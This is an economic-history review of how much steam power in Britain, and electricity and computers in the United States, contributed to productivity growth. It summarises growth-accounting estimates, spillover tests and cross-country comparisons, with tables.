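Other historians think growth accounting misses the main reason energy matters. E. A. Wrigley argued that all earlier economies were limited by their land, since it supplied food for workers, fodder for horses and wood for fuel. Coal removed this limit. By the mid-19th century, Britain could not have replaced its coal with firewood even by planting trees on all its land. Robert Allen argued that Britain's high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to develop machines that used energy in place of labour. Early steam engines burned so much coal that few other countries had any reason to use them.

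David Stern and Astrid Kander put a version of this argument into a growth model in 2012, using two centuries of Swedish data. They estimated that energy is a poor substitute for labour and capital, so adding workers and machines raises output little when energy is scarce, and adding energy matters much less once it is abundant. They found that the growing supply of energy was a major cause of Swedish growth, especially before about 1950.

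This result challenges the method behind Crafts's estimates, which weights steam by its small share of income. If energy and other inputs are strongly complementary, the loss from having no steam power could be many times larger than that share suggests. The oil shocks of the 1970s similarly did more damage than oil's initial share of spending implied.

Steam engines supplied about a fifth of the power in Kanefsky's figures for Britain in 1800, about half in 1830 and nearly all of it in 1907. Replacing the steam power of 1907 with water power would have required more than 40 times the amount in use in 1870, its recorded peak, and British rivers could hardly have supplied that. The energy argument is therefore convincing for the later 19th century but weak for the period before 1830, when most power still came from other sources.

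Coal also had important uses that needed no steam engine, such as heating homes and fuelling ironmasters' furnaces. Steam pumps did make deeper mines possible, but Newcomen's engine could have done much of that pumping. So Wrigley may be right that Britain could not have kept growing without coal, even though Crafts is right that steam engines added little to growth before 1830.

### Spillovers to other industries

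Growth accounting does not count improvements that steam prompted in other industries as part of steam's contribution. Cotton is the obvious place to look for such improvements, since it had both the fastest productivity growth and many of the engines. But inventors had designed the early textile machines for other kinds of power. Richard Arkwright's spinning machine, patented in the same year as Watt's engine, became known as the water frame because waterwheels drove it. Von Tunzelmann thought that any important improvements in textile machinery due to steam came only between 1847 and 1860.

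Spillovers are more plausible after 1850. In *A General Purpose Technology at Work*, Rosenberg and Trajtenberg (2001) studied the Corliss engine, an American design whose improved valves saved fuel and delivered smooth, continuous power. Water-powered factories had to stand beside suitable rivers. They argue that better steam engines let manufacturers move to cities, where they could operate on a larger scale and benefit from nearby firms. Britain installed its first Corliss engine in 1861. Crafts accepts that spillovers may have been much more important from then on, which would strengthen his conclusion that steam had its main effect in the second half of the century.

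American census records only partly support the argument about cities. In *Industrialization and Urbanization*, Kim used records of individual firms from 1850 to 1880 and found that steam-powered firms were more likely than water-powered ones to be in towns. But adopting steam did little to make the country more urban.

Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence of cause and effect in *Gaining Steam*. They digitised census records of American flour and lumber mills for 1850–80, when the share of mills using steam rose from 10 to 40 percent. They compared counties by their rivers' potential waterpower rather than by their use of steam, because steam may have spread fastest in places that were growing anyway. Potential waterpower depends on the combination of water flow and changes in height, and they controlled for each of these separately, as well as for access to coal and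 markets.

As steam became cheaper, counties with little waterpower adopted it faster, and their mills grew faster in number and output. These counties also gained more makers of engines and boilers, and steam spread faster in their other industries. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that mills were more likely to adopt steam when others nearby used it, but that this spillover was not strong. In their model, a temporary subsidy for steam would not have permanently changed how many mills used it.

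These results show that steam raised output where water was scarce. They don't show how much it raised national output, because they compare counties and some of the growth came at the expense of existing water-powered mills. Overall, those mills lost more from new competitors than they gained from being able to switch to steam.

### Evidence from American workshops

In *Steam Power, Establishment Size, and Labor Productivity Growth*, Atack, Bateman and Margo (2008) compared establishments across American manufacturing. They found that those using steam had higher labour productivity than others of similar size, industry and location, and that the advantage was greater in larger establishments. They credit the spread of steam with 22 to 41 percent of the growth in manufacturing labour productivity between 1850 and 1880. This is a share of growth in one sector, so it is not comparable with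 steam's share of the British acceleration.

An unusually detailed government survey makes it possible to compare the same work with and without powered machinery. In 1894 Congress asked the US Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to investigate how machinery affected production. Wright's staff chose more than 600 precisely defined products, such as a steel garden rake with 14 teeth, and recorded every step in making them, both by hand and in a modern factory. For each step, they noted the tools, the source of power, the number of workers and the time taken. They published the results in 1899 but had no way to summarise so much data.

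In *Mechanization Takes Command?* (2022), Atack, Margo and Rhode digitised the survey and analysed 4,405 steps that appeared in both hand and factory production. On average, the factories needed 17 percent of the labour time of hand production, so labour productivity was nearly six times as high. Powered machinery did 55 percent of the steps, and almost all of it ran on steam.

Atack and colleagues then compared powered and unpowered steps in making the same product. Powered machinery reduced labour time by a further 65 percent. This accounts for 32.5 percent of the total difference between hand and factory production, measured in logarithms so that the contributions add up. Powered machinery raised productivity by a factor of about 1.8 and everything else by about 3.3, which multiply to the sixfold difference. Even steps without powered machinery took, on average, less than a third as long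 in factories as in hand production.

The estimate could be too high if factory owners mechanised the steps where they expected to save the most time. To allow for this, Atack and colleagues asked an expert in the history of technology to judge which tasks machines could have done by the end of the 19th century. The expert worked from a list of the words that described each task, such as "sewing", "cutting" and "overseeing", without seeing the survey itself. Using only the differences in mechanisation that these judgements predicted, Atack and colleagues estimated that powered machinery explains 23.5 percent of the gap. The margin of error includes the first estimate.

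Atack and colleagues think the survey may exaggerate the overall difference in productivity between hand and factory production. Wright's staff looked for the most modern factories, the products they surveyed were not a representative sample of American manufacturing, and the records of hand production were on average 27 years older than those of the factories. But Atack and colleagues see no reason why the share due to powered machinery should be exaggerated. That share reflects the machines as well as the engines that drove them, and waterwheels could have driven many of the same machines.

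Much of the remaining difference came from how the factories organised work. They divided production into more steps and gave each worker fewer of them, which accounts for about 16 percent of the gap. Large production runs and shorter working days account for another 2 to 3 percent each. These figures are correlations, and Atack and colleagues do not claim they are causal. They think better transport was critical to the division of labour, because it gave factories access to markets large enough to make specialisation profitable. Steam railways provided much of that transport, so some of the gain from reorganising work may also be due to steam.

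## How much did electricity add to American growth?

The strongest case for crediting a growth acceleration to one technology comes from American factories in the 1920s. According to the economist John Kendrick, TFP growth in manufacturing jumped from 0.5 percent a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3 percent in 1919–29, just as factories were fitting electric motors to their machines. But manufacturing made up only about 30 percent of the economy, and spending on electricity and electrical equipment made up a far smaller share. Electricity can explain much of the economy-wide acceleration only if it caused large spillovers, and economists disagree about their size.

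### Electric motors in factories

In factories that ran on steam or water, a central engine or wheel turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Electricity made it possible to give each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. The historian Warren Devine listed several ways unit drive saved capital. Manufacturers could arrange machines more flexibly, move materials more easily, and use lighter, single-storey buildings.

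David and Wright (1999) report in *Early twentieth century productivity growth dynamics* that output per unit of capital, which had been stable or falling, rose in many manufacturing industries after the First World War, while labour productivity growth did not slow. Replacing workers with machines raises output per worker but usually lowers output per unit of capital, so it can't explain a rise in both. Unit drive can, because it let manufacturers produce more with cheaper buildings.

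David and Wright also compared industries and found that TFP growth accelerated more in those that had adopted unit drive more widely. On this evidence, unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s, half of the 4.8-point acceleration.

David and Wright attribute the surge in productivity to electrification combined with the end of mass immigration from Europe, rising real wages, and changes in how employers hired and managed workers. In a companion paper, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, they decline to offer "a purely technological explanation". If the industries that installed motors fastest also improved their management most, some of the gains from better management would look like gains from motors in a comparison between industries.

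### From factories to the whole economy

In the 2001 paper, Crafts multiplied the 2.4 points by manufacturing's share of GDP to get a spillover for the whole economy of about 0.7 points a year. He assumed there were no spillovers outside manufacturing or before 1919, and added electricity's direct contributions, as measured by growth accounting.

| Source of growth, 1919–29 | Calculation | Percentage points a year |
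|---|---|---|
| Investment by power companies | 2.4% income share × 7.4% growth | 0.18 |
| Rising efficiency of power companies | 0.9% output share × 2.4% growth | 0.02 |
| Rising efficiency in making electrical machinery | 0.8% output share × 3.5% growth | 0.03 |
| Investment in electrical equipment by other firms | 0.6% income share × 8.0% growth | 0.05 |
| Spillovers in manufacturing | 2.4 points × about 30% of GDP | 0.70 |
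| Total | | 0.98 |

Including spillovers, electricity accounted for 47 percent of the growth in American GDP per person in the 1920s. Without spillovers, it contributed about 0.3 percentage points a year, less than steam contributed in Britain between 1850 and 1870.

Crafts puts electricity's contribution from 1899 to 1929 at 0.56 points a year, which implies about 0.35 points before 1919. The direct contribution was therefore no larger in the 1920s than before, and spillovers account for all of electricity's part in the acceleration. The pre-1919 figure is probably too high, because Crafts applied 1925 income shares to the whole period, and electrical equipment made up less of the capital stock in 1900. But even if electricity had contributed nothing before 1919, its direct contribution could explain a rise of only 0.3 points.

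The 0.7 points may also leave out some spillovers. Crafts notes that researchers had not seriously studied whether electricity led offices to reorganise their work, as it did factories.

### Electricity's part in 38 industries

In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) rebuilt Kendrick's estimates for 1899–1941. They divided the private economy into 38 industries, including some that Kendrick had not measured separately, such as construction, shops and finance. This raised the share of the private economy covered by industry-level estimates from 54 to 78 percent.

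Bakker and colleagues also corrected the measure of labour. Kendrick had counted an improvement in labour quality when workers moved into better-paid occupations, but not when workers within an occupation became better educated. The share of Americans aged 14 to 17 enrolled in high school rose from 11 percent in 1900 to 68 percent in 1938. They estimate that labour quality grew by 0.8 percent a year, compared with Kendrick's 0.3 percent. This lowers estimated TFP growth from 1.7 to 1.3 percent a year, or about 60 percent of labour productivity growth, compared with the seven-eighths that Solow had found.

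Each industry's contribution here is its TFP growth multiplied by its share of value added, which is the value of its output minus what it bought from other industries. TFP in electricity supply grew by 5.0 percent a year, faster than in almost any other industry. But the power companies produced only 1.4 percent of value added, so they contributed 0.07 percentage points a year. TFP in wholesale and retail trade grew by only 1.6 percent a year, but trade was ten times as large and contributed 0.22 points, more than any other industry. Railways and farming came next.

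Power companies and makers of electrical machinery together contributed 0.07 percentage points of the 1.63 percent annual growth in TFP in the 1920s, down from 0.09 points in the 1910s. By these figures, as by Crafts's, electricity played no part in the acceleration unless it raised productivity in the industries that used it.

### The test for spillovers

Bakker and colleagues looked for such an effect in 19 manufacturing industries, using a method similar to David and Wright's. For each industry, they calculated how much faster TFP grew in 1919–29 than in 1899–1919, and compared this acceleration with the growth of electric horsepower per hour worked. Each extra percentage point of annual growth in electric horsepower per hour worked was associated with 0.19 percentage points more acceleration in TFP growth.

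This relationship is statistically significant, but differences in electrification account for only 22 percent of the variation in acceleration between industries. The regression implies that TFP growth would have accelerated by 2.4 percentage points a year in an industry where electric power per hour did not grow. When Bakker and colleagues repeated the test for 1929–41, the relationship disappeared.

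One estimate is that spillovers from electricity added 0.60 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth in manufacturing in the 1920s, or 0.16 points in the private economy as a whole. Adding electricity's direct contribution of 0.07 points brings the estimate to 0.23 points, or 14 percent of TFP growth in that decade.

*A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2015), an earlier version of the study, put the spillover in manufacturing at 1.26 points, about twice the later estimate. The strength of the relationship is nearly the same in both versions, but the earlier one applied it to growth in electric power of 6.2 percent a year, while the later figure implies growth of only about 3.2 percent.

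Electricity's share of the acceleration depends heavily on which estimate is right. TFP growth in the private economy rose by 0.85 percentage points, from an average of 0.79 percent a year in 1899–1919 to 1.63 percent in 1919–29. The shares below are calculated from the published figures.

| Estimate of spillovers | In manufacturing | In the whole economy | Share of the rise in TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
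| David and Wright, as converted by Crafts | 2.4 points | 0.7 points | 83% |
| Bakker and colleagues, 2015 version | 1.26 points | 0.33 points | 39% |
| Bakker and colleagues, 2017 version | 0.60 points | 0.16 points | 19% |

The lower estimates deserve more weight because they use better data on labour quality. But 19 industries is a small sample. Comparing industries also overstates the spillover if well-run industries both electrified quickly and improved for other reasons, and understates it if electricity helped every industry by a similar amount, because the method detects only differences between industries.

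### Yeast and mushrooms

Another way to look for a shared cause is to check how evenly productivity grew across industries. In 1998 the economist Arnold Harberger compared two patterns of productivity growth to yeast and mushrooms. A general-purpose technology might raise productivity in every industry, as yeast makes bread rise evenly. When each industry improves for its own reasons, growth appears in unpredictable places, as mushrooms do. Harberger thought that growth usually followed the mushroom pattern, and described the 1920s as the decade of cars and rubber tyres.

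The 2015 version by Bakker and colleagues measures how evenly growth was spread across industries. They ranked industries from the fastest TFP growth to the slowest and plotted their cumulative contribution to growth against their cumulative share of the economy. If TFP grows at the same rate in every industry, the plot is a straight diagonal line. If TFP grows fast in a few industries and declines in others, the plot rises steeply and then falls back. The Harberger coefficient is the area between the plot and the diagonal divided by the whole area under the plot, so it is zero when growth is even.

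| Harberger coefficient | 1899–1909 | 1909–19 | 1919–29 | 1929–41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All measured industries | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Manufacturing | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Growth was very even across industries in the 1920s, especially in manufacturing, where TFP grew by more than 2 percent a year in all 19 industries. The uneven figures for 1909–19 may reflect disruption from the First World War. For comparison, the coefficient for the United States during the computer boom of 1995–2003 was 0.52.

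Growth can be spread evenly across industries because of a single technology such as electricity, or because of many separate improvements, as long as few industries decline. Bakker and colleagues therefore divided manufacturing growth into an electrical part and the rest. If electricity had driven the growth across industries, its contribution should have been more even than growth as a whole. It was less even, with a coefficient of 0.30 compared with 0.18 for overall growth. The fastest-growing industries also changed from one period to the next, and an industry's rank in the 1910s did not predict its rank in the 1920s at all.

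The data therefore show a yeast-like pattern, but it probably had no single cause. The evidence for separate causes is weaker than the evidence against electricity as the only cause. The electrical part of each industry's growth was estimated mainly from how fast the industry installed motors, so the estimate would miss a benefit that all industries shared equally. Such a benefit need not have come from electricity. Bakker and colleagues credit an American innovation system that let new firms and methods drive out old ones, and the economist Richard Langlois takes a similar view in a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 4323* (2023).

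Sweden also electrified its industry early in the twentieth century. In *Yeast or mushrooms?*, Prado (2013) found that productivity growth in Swedish manufacturing between 1869 and 1912 tended to be concentrated in particular industries rather than spread evenly across them. Labour productivity growth was more even after 1900, when electricity was spreading quickly, but Prado did not measure how much of that growth came from electricity.

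### Gordon's "one big wave"

Robert Gordon credits a group of technologies rather than electricity alone. He describes American TFP growth between 1891 and 1972 as "one big wave" that came from a few great inventions and is unlikely to recur. He estimated in 2016 that TFP grew 1.89 percent a year in 1920–70, compared with 0.46 percent in 1890–1920 and 0.64 percent in 1970–2014.

Gordon's great inventions fall into four clusters: electricity, the internal combustion engine and what followed from it, chemicals and related products, and entertainment and communications. Gordon did not calculate how much each cluster contributed to growth, so Bakker and colleagues did, by assigning industries to the clusters.

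| Share of TFP growth | 1899–1909 | 1909–19 | 1919–29 | 1929–41 | 1899–1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2% | 11% | 4% | 9% | 7% |
| Internal combustion engine | 22% | 16% | 19% | 32% | 24% |
| Chemicals, oil and rubber | 2% | 0% | 15% | 2% | 5% |
| Entertainment and communications | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| All four | 29% | 36% | 40% | 45% | 38% |

Much of this total depends on how Bakker and colleagues classify wholesale and retail trade. Gordon counts supermarkets as a result of the internal combustion engine, so they put all of trade in that cluster. Trade accounts for 17 of the 38 percent. Cars and lorries did help shops, but so did the growth of national chains and self-service, which did not obviously depend on the engine. Without trade, the great inventions account for 21 percent of TFP growth, which is still a lot for industries that produced only 9 percent of value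 added.

These shares exclude spillovers. To estimate them for the 1930s, Bakker and colleagues repeated their test using all the capital that embodied the great inventions, such as vehicles and electrical equipment. They found a weak positive relationship between this capital and TFP growth in manufacturing, but none across all industries. Counting only the manufacturing spillovers raises the great inventions' share to about 50 percent in the 1920s and 55 percent in the 1930s.

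Bakker and colleagues conclude that the great inventions did not dominate growth. *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy*, the published version (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019), calls them "less dominant" than the leading technologies of the British Industrial Revolution. Gordon could fairly reply that half of all TFP growth is a lot. But even the upper figures combine four groups of inventions, each containing several technologies, so they do not support crediting the wave to electricity or any other single technology.

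### Field's claim for the 1930s

Alexander Field argued in 2003 that the 1930s were the "most technologically progressive decade" of the twentieth century, despite the Great Depression. If that is right, productivity grew fastest after the years when factories switched to unit drive most rapidly.

Kendrick had ended his comparison in 1937, when the economy was still depressed. Field extended it to 1941 and calculated TFP growth of 2.31 percent a year in the private economy outside farming. He also found that manufacturing dominated growth in the 1920s, but that in the 1930s transport, public utilities and trade together contributed about as much as manufacturing.

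Bakker and colleagues reject Field's claim about the rate of TFP growth. After correcting for labour quality and using a better measure of capital, they estimate that TFP in the private economy grew by 1.86 percent a year in 1929–41, slower than the 1.98 percent in 1948–60 and 2.21 percent in 1960–73. But their results strengthen his claim about the source of that growth. In the 2015 version of their paper, they estimate that manufacturing's share of TFP growth outside farming fell from 74 percent in the 1920s to 36 percent in the 1930s, a larger fall than Field had found.

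Field later argued that the economy still had idle capacity in 1941, when 9.9 percent of workers were unemployed, and that TFP would have grown by 2.78 percent a year without this slack. Bakker and colleagues reply that this unemployment figure counts people in government relief jobs, and that the rate was 6.0 percent without them. Factory wages rose by 10.6 percent in 1941, which suggests that employers were already short of workers. By their calculation, only an adjustment as large as Field's would make the 1930s the period of fastest TFP growth.

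Other choices of method can also change the ranking. Moses Abramovitz and Paul David, whom Field cites, found that TFP grew faster in 1948–66 than in 1929–48, but that the order reversed when they adjusted for the age of the capital stock.

Both sides agree that TFP grew quickly in the 1930s, and Bakker and colleagues estimate that it grew faster than in the 1920s. Electricity's direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.16 percentage points a year, but the spillovers from factory motors had disappeared. Most of the growth came from other sources, including wholesale and retail trade, which contributed 0.49 points.

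### Electrification in other countries

If electricity caused the American surge, other countries should have had similar surges as their factories electrified. Ristuccia and Solomou tested this in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* by comparing electricity use per worker with labour productivity in the manufacturing industries of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan.

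For much of the period, American factories used three times as much electricity per worker as European ones, partly because electricity was cheaper in the United States. The other four countries used about as much per worker in the early 1920s as the United States had around 1907, and about as much in the mid-1930s as it had in 1920. These four countries electrified along similar paths, so if electricity raised productivity generally, the gains should have appeared in all of them at similar times.

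| Country | Labour productivity growth in manufacturing between the wars |
|---|---|
| United States | About 5% a year in the 1920s, but a milder rise in the long-run trend |
| Britain | Faster in both the 1920s and 1930s, at about twice the rate before 1913 |
| Japan | Somewhat faster, with large swings |
| France | About twice the earlier rate in the 1920s, then stagnation |
| Germany | 2.8% a year in 1925–38 against 2.1% before 1913, not a statistically significant rise |

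Ristuccia and Solomou conclude that electrification brought no general productivity bonus. They found little sign of one within Britain either. Between 1930 and 1935, electricity use grew faster than output in 79 of 108 British industries. But the correlation between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in labour productivity was only 0.22, so electrification accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in labour productivity growth between industries. A rough estimate of the correlation with TFP growth was higher, at 0.39.

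These results show that electrification did not guarantee faster growth, but they do not show that it contributed little. Ristuccia and Solomou accept that other events could have hidden its effects. France stayed on the gold standard in the 1930s, and Germany suffered economic shocks in both decades. The British comparison covers only five years of slump and recovery, a short time for factories to reorganise around new motors.

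*The role of production factor quality and technology diffusion* (2016), by Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, estimates how much the spread of electricity and ICT raised TFP in 17 countries from 1890 to 2013, after allowing for education and the age of equipment. Electricity helps explain the American lead in the 1930s and 1940s, but the two technologies leave much of Gordon's wave unexplained, along with between 0.6 and 1 percentage point of annual growth. Bergeaud and colleagues assume that a given increase in electricity use had the same effect in every country and every decade. The different experiences of Britain, France and Germany make that assumption doubtful, so the estimate is better read as an average than as a measure of what electricity did for the United States in the 1920s.

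## How much did computers add to growth?

In July 1987 Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had been buying computers for decades, yet labour productivity had grown slowly since the early 1970s. Economists call this the Solow paradox. In 1995 productivity growth rose to about twice its earlier rate and stayed there for nine years. The main growth accounts attribute between half and all of this acceleration to ICT, depending mostly on which years they compare.

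The paradox looks smaller in hindsight, because in 1987 computers were still too small a part of the capital stock to add much to growth, and most early studies left out software and communications equipment. Together, these three kinds of ICT added 0.68 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth in 1974–90, half of the total and more than steam ever added in Britain. Crafts argues that the real puzzle is why economists expected more so soon.

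### The accounts for the late 1990s

The best-known accounts come from *Information Technology and Productivity* (Oliner and Sichel, 2002), which adds the gain from using more ICT equipment to the gain from making that equipment more efficiently.

| Percentage points a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 | Change after 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of ICT capital | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 | +0.56 |
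| TFP growth in making ICT | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 | +0.36 |
| Total for ICT | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.79 | +0.92 |
| Other capital | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.17 | +0.11 |
| Labour quality | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| TFP growth in other industries | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.23 | +0.06 |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 | +0.89 |

ICT's contribution rose by 0.92 percentage points and labour productivity growth rose by 0.89, so in the accounting sense ICT accounts for the whole acceleration. Changes in the other sources of growth roughly cancelled out. By the same kind of calculation, steam accounts for about a third of the British acceleration.

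Computer chips account for 0.29 of the 0.92 points. Oliner and Sichel infer chip makers' TFP growth from the price of chips, which fell faster after 1995. Dale Jorgenson attributed the faster fall to a new generation of chip technology arriving every two years instead of every three. *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) cites later research that supports this explanation but also finds that chip makers' margins narrowed between 1995 and 2001, which accounts for part of the fall in prices. If half of the chip makers' extra contribution reflected narrower margins instead of faster TFP growth, ICT's share of the acceleration would drop from 103 to 87 percent.

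Quality-adjusted prices matter less for measuring the acceleration after 1995 than for comparing ICT with steam. They raise ICT's measured contribution both before and after 1995, so most of the effect disappears when economists subtract one period from the other. Official figures probably understate the growth of software, however. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) point out in *Raising the Speed Limit* that official price indexes for nearly two-thirds of software investment assumed that programmers never became more productive.

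Jorgenson and Stiroh estimate a smaller contribution from ICT capital than Oliner and Sichel do: 0.35 percentage points a year in 1973–90, 0.40 in 1990–95 and 0.76 in 1995–98. Most of the difference comes from Jorgenson and Stiroh's broader measure of output. By their estimates, the greater use of ICT explains roughly a third of the acceleration, compared with more than 60 percent by Oliner and Sichel's. Both pairs also add a contribution from the industries that make ICT.

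### The business cycle

Labour productivity usually rises in a boom, because firms work their staff and machines harder before they hire or invest. Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that much of the improvement in industries that used ICT was of this temporary kind.

Oliner and colleagues used the length of the working week to estimate how hard firms were using workers and machines, reasoning that firms which lengthen the week also run their machines more and ask for more effort. They estimate that harder use of both added 0.16 points to the acceleration of 1995–2000. But firms were also diverting staff time to installing new equipment, which subtracted 0.15 points. The two effects nearly cancel, and ICT still explains the whole acceleration.

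The business cycle affects the result for 1996–2001 because that period ends in a recession. When Oliner and Sichel ended the period in 2000, the acceleration was 1.00 percentage points, and ICT explained about 90 percent of it. Adding 2001 cut the acceleration to 0.89 points, mainly because the recession lowered TFP growth outside the computer and chip industries. This raised ICT's share of the acceleration.

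### The years after 2000

Productivity growth rose after 2000, even though the technology boom had collapsed, firms had cut back their ICT investment, and many analysts expected a slowdown. It increased from 2.51 percent a year in 1995–2000 to 2.86 percent in 2000–06, while ICT's contribution fell from 1.84 to 1.12 percentage points. TFP growth outside the ICT industries more than made up for that decline, rising from 0.36 to 1.17 points.

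In their later accounts, Byrne and colleagues treat 1995–2004 as a single period, which includes several of these years. With these years included, ICT's share of the acceleration is only about half.

| Source | Periods compared | Rise in labour productivity growth | Rise in ICT's contribution | ICT's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliner and Sichel | 1991–95 and 1996–2001 | 0.89 points | 0.92 points | 103% |
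| Oliner and colleagues | 1973–95 and 1995–2000 | 1.04 points | 1.10 points | 106% |
| Byrne and colleagues | 1974–95 and 1995–2004 | 1.50 points | 0.73 points | 49% |

The last estimate is the best guide to the surge as a whole, because it uses revised data and covers all nine years. It attributes 0.77 percentage points of the acceleration to faster TFP growth in industries that did not make ICT. If ICT also caused that faster growth, through spillovers, it could account for nearly all of the acceleration.

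### Evidence of spillovers

Economists disagreed on how much TFP growth outside the ICT industries had risen. The Chicago Fed (2003) compared four estimates covering slightly different years. They ranged from 0.06 percentage points, by Oliner and Sichel, to 1.08 percentage points, by the Council of Economic Advisers. Only a rise near the top of that range would be consistent with large spillovers.

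Early studies of industries found little sign that computers had raised productivity growth. Using data on American industries from 1974 to 1991, Kevin Stiroh could not reject the hypothesis that investment in computers had no effect on TFP growth. Jorgenson and Stiroh reached a similar view with data up to 1998. Finance and other services had bought a great deal of ICT, yet their productivity was growing slowly. Jorgenson and Stiroh concede that poor measures of what banks and insurers produce may partly explain this.

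Studies of individual firms were more encouraging. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, whose work Crafts cites, reported that firms that used computers to reorganise their work became substantially more productive, often after a delay. The industry as a whole may gain less, since a firm that reorganises well may take customers from its rivals.

The industry evidence also changed as more data arrived. By 2001 Stiroh had found that the industries that used ICT most intensively contributed most to the productivity revival. In *Productivity, IT, and the New Economy* he credits the revival to the benefits these industries gained from ICT as well as to advances in making the equipment. But labour productivity may have grown faster in those industries only because they had more equipment, which the accounts already include.

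The case for spillovers is weaker for the years after 2000. Oliner and colleagues found that an industry's ICT capital was linked to changes in its productivity growth in the 1990s but not afterwards. The industries whose profits had fallen most by 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains in the next few years, which supports Gordon's suggestion that firms were cutting costs to restore their profits. Delayed benefits from ICT bought in the 1990s may also have contributed, but TFP growth outside ICT was fastest in the years when its link with ICT was hardest to find.

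### Why the surge ended

In 2004–12 labour productivity grew by 1.56 percent a year, the same rate Byrne and colleagues give for 1974–95. ICT's contribution fell by 0.86 points to 0.64, slightly less than before the surge. TFP growth in other industries fell by 0.84 points, to almost zero. Small increases in other contributions, including that of workforce skills, limited the total fall in labour productivity growth to 1.50 points.

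The slowdown began several years before the financial crisis of 2008, so the crisis can't have started it, though it may have prolonged it. The economist John Fernald traced the slowdown to industries that made ICT or used it intensively. He interpreted it as a return to normal after an exceptional decade in which ICT had raised the level of productivity. On this view, firms had made a one-time gain by reorganising their warehouses and offices around computers.

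Gordon went further and argued that the ICT revolution had mostly run its course. The accounts support him on the size of ICT's contribution, but the technology was still improving. Until 1993 the chip industry took about three years to shrink the smallest feature on a chip by 30 percent, and from then until 2012 it took about two. Chip performance improved by around 30 percent a year from 2001 to 2012, though this was slower than in the 1990s.

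ICT's contribution fell partly because firms moved production of the equipment abroad. The share of American business output from computers, chips and communications equipment fell by more than 70 percent from its peak in 2000. This smaller share gives the industry's TFP growth less weight in the American accounts, however fast the technology improves.

Mismeasurement is another possible explanation. The official price index for microprocessors fell by about 50 percent a year up to 2007 but hardly fell in 2012. Byrne and colleagues suspected that Intel was selling its older chips below their list prices, so they estimated prices using only each chip's price when it first went on sale. A Federal Reserve index that includes their estimates fell by 36 percent a year between 2006 and 2011.

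Such errors are too small to explain the slowdown, though. The industries that make ICT have always produced less than 7 percent of business output. For errors in measuring them to account for the 1.5-point fall, statisticians would have had to understate those industries' growth by over 20 percentage points a year more after 2004 than before. Errors in measuring other industries might contribute, but only if they also became worse after 2004.

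Optimists expected a second surge in productivity growth, but growth slowed over the next few years. *Will history repeat itself?*, a comment on the work of Byrne and colleagues, points out that productivity growth also slowed partway through the spread of electricity before speeding up again. Byrne and colleagues projected growth of about 1.8 percent a year. But Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *Prices of High-tech Products, Mismeasurement, and Pace of Innovation*, report that labour productivity in the business sector grew by just over half a percent a year from 2010 to 2015.

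### Europe bought computers too

European firms could buy the same computers and software as American firms. *ICT and Europe's Productivity Performance* (Inklaar, O'Mahony and Timmer, 2003) compared the United States with France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain, which together produced about 70 percent of the European Union's output.

| Percentage points a year | Europe, 1979–95 | Europe, 1995–2000 | United States, 1979–95 | United States, 1995–2000 |
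|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT capital deepening | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Other capital deepening | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| TFP growth | 0.94 | 1.07 | 0.26 | 1.05 |
| Labour quality and shifts between industries | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Labour productivity growth | 2.30 | 2.02 | 1.21 | 2.46 |

The contribution of ICT capital to growth rose in both the United States and Europe, but only half as much in Europe. Labour productivity growth doubled in the United States and fell slightly in Europe. Of the four European countries, only Britain grew faster after 1995 than before.

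Europe's slowdown came mostly from weaker investment in non-ICT capital. Wages rose slowly in the 1990s, and Inklaar and colleagues think this led European firms to hire more workers instead of buying machinery. If investment in non-ICT capital had held up, labour productivity growth would have risen a little. In growth-accounting terms, the slowdown would have been worse without the extra ICT capital.

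The comparison counts more strongly against the claim that ICT produced large spillovers wherever firms installed it. American labour productivity growth changed by 1.52 percentage points more than Europe's. The difference in ICT investment accounts for 0.21 points of this, or about a seventh, and the difference in TFP growth accounts for 0.66 points. A few service industries, such as trade and finance, made much of the ICT investment in both places, but their TFP growth sped up only in the United States.

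More equipment might not have closed the gap. Cette, Devillard and Spiezia (2020), in *Growth factors in developed countries*, estimate that the United States had 40 percent more ICT capital relative to GDP than the euro area in 2019. But France and the Netherlands had ratios close to that of the United States, and neither had shared in the surge of the late 1990s. Cette and colleagues suggest that education and rules on hiring and competition affect how well firms can use ICT. If so, part of the credit for the American surge belongs to those conditions.

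### Steam, electricity and computers compared

The table combines estimates by Crafts with the later ICT figures from Byrne and colleagues. The last row is a new calculation that multiplies each period's contribution by its length and compounds the result.

| | Steam, Britain | Electricity, United States | ICT, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of national income earned by its capital | 3.3% in 1850–70, 4.9% in 1870–1910 | 3.0% in the 1920s | 3.3% in 1974–90, 6.3% in 1996–2001 |
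| Peak contribution, without spillovers | 0.41 points a year | 0.28 points a year | 1.50 points a year |
| Years of the peak | 1850–70 | 1919–29 | 1995–2004 |
| Years included in the total | 1830–1910 | 1899–1929 | 1974–2012 |
| Total added to productivity over those years | 28% | 10%, or 18% with spillovers | 42% |

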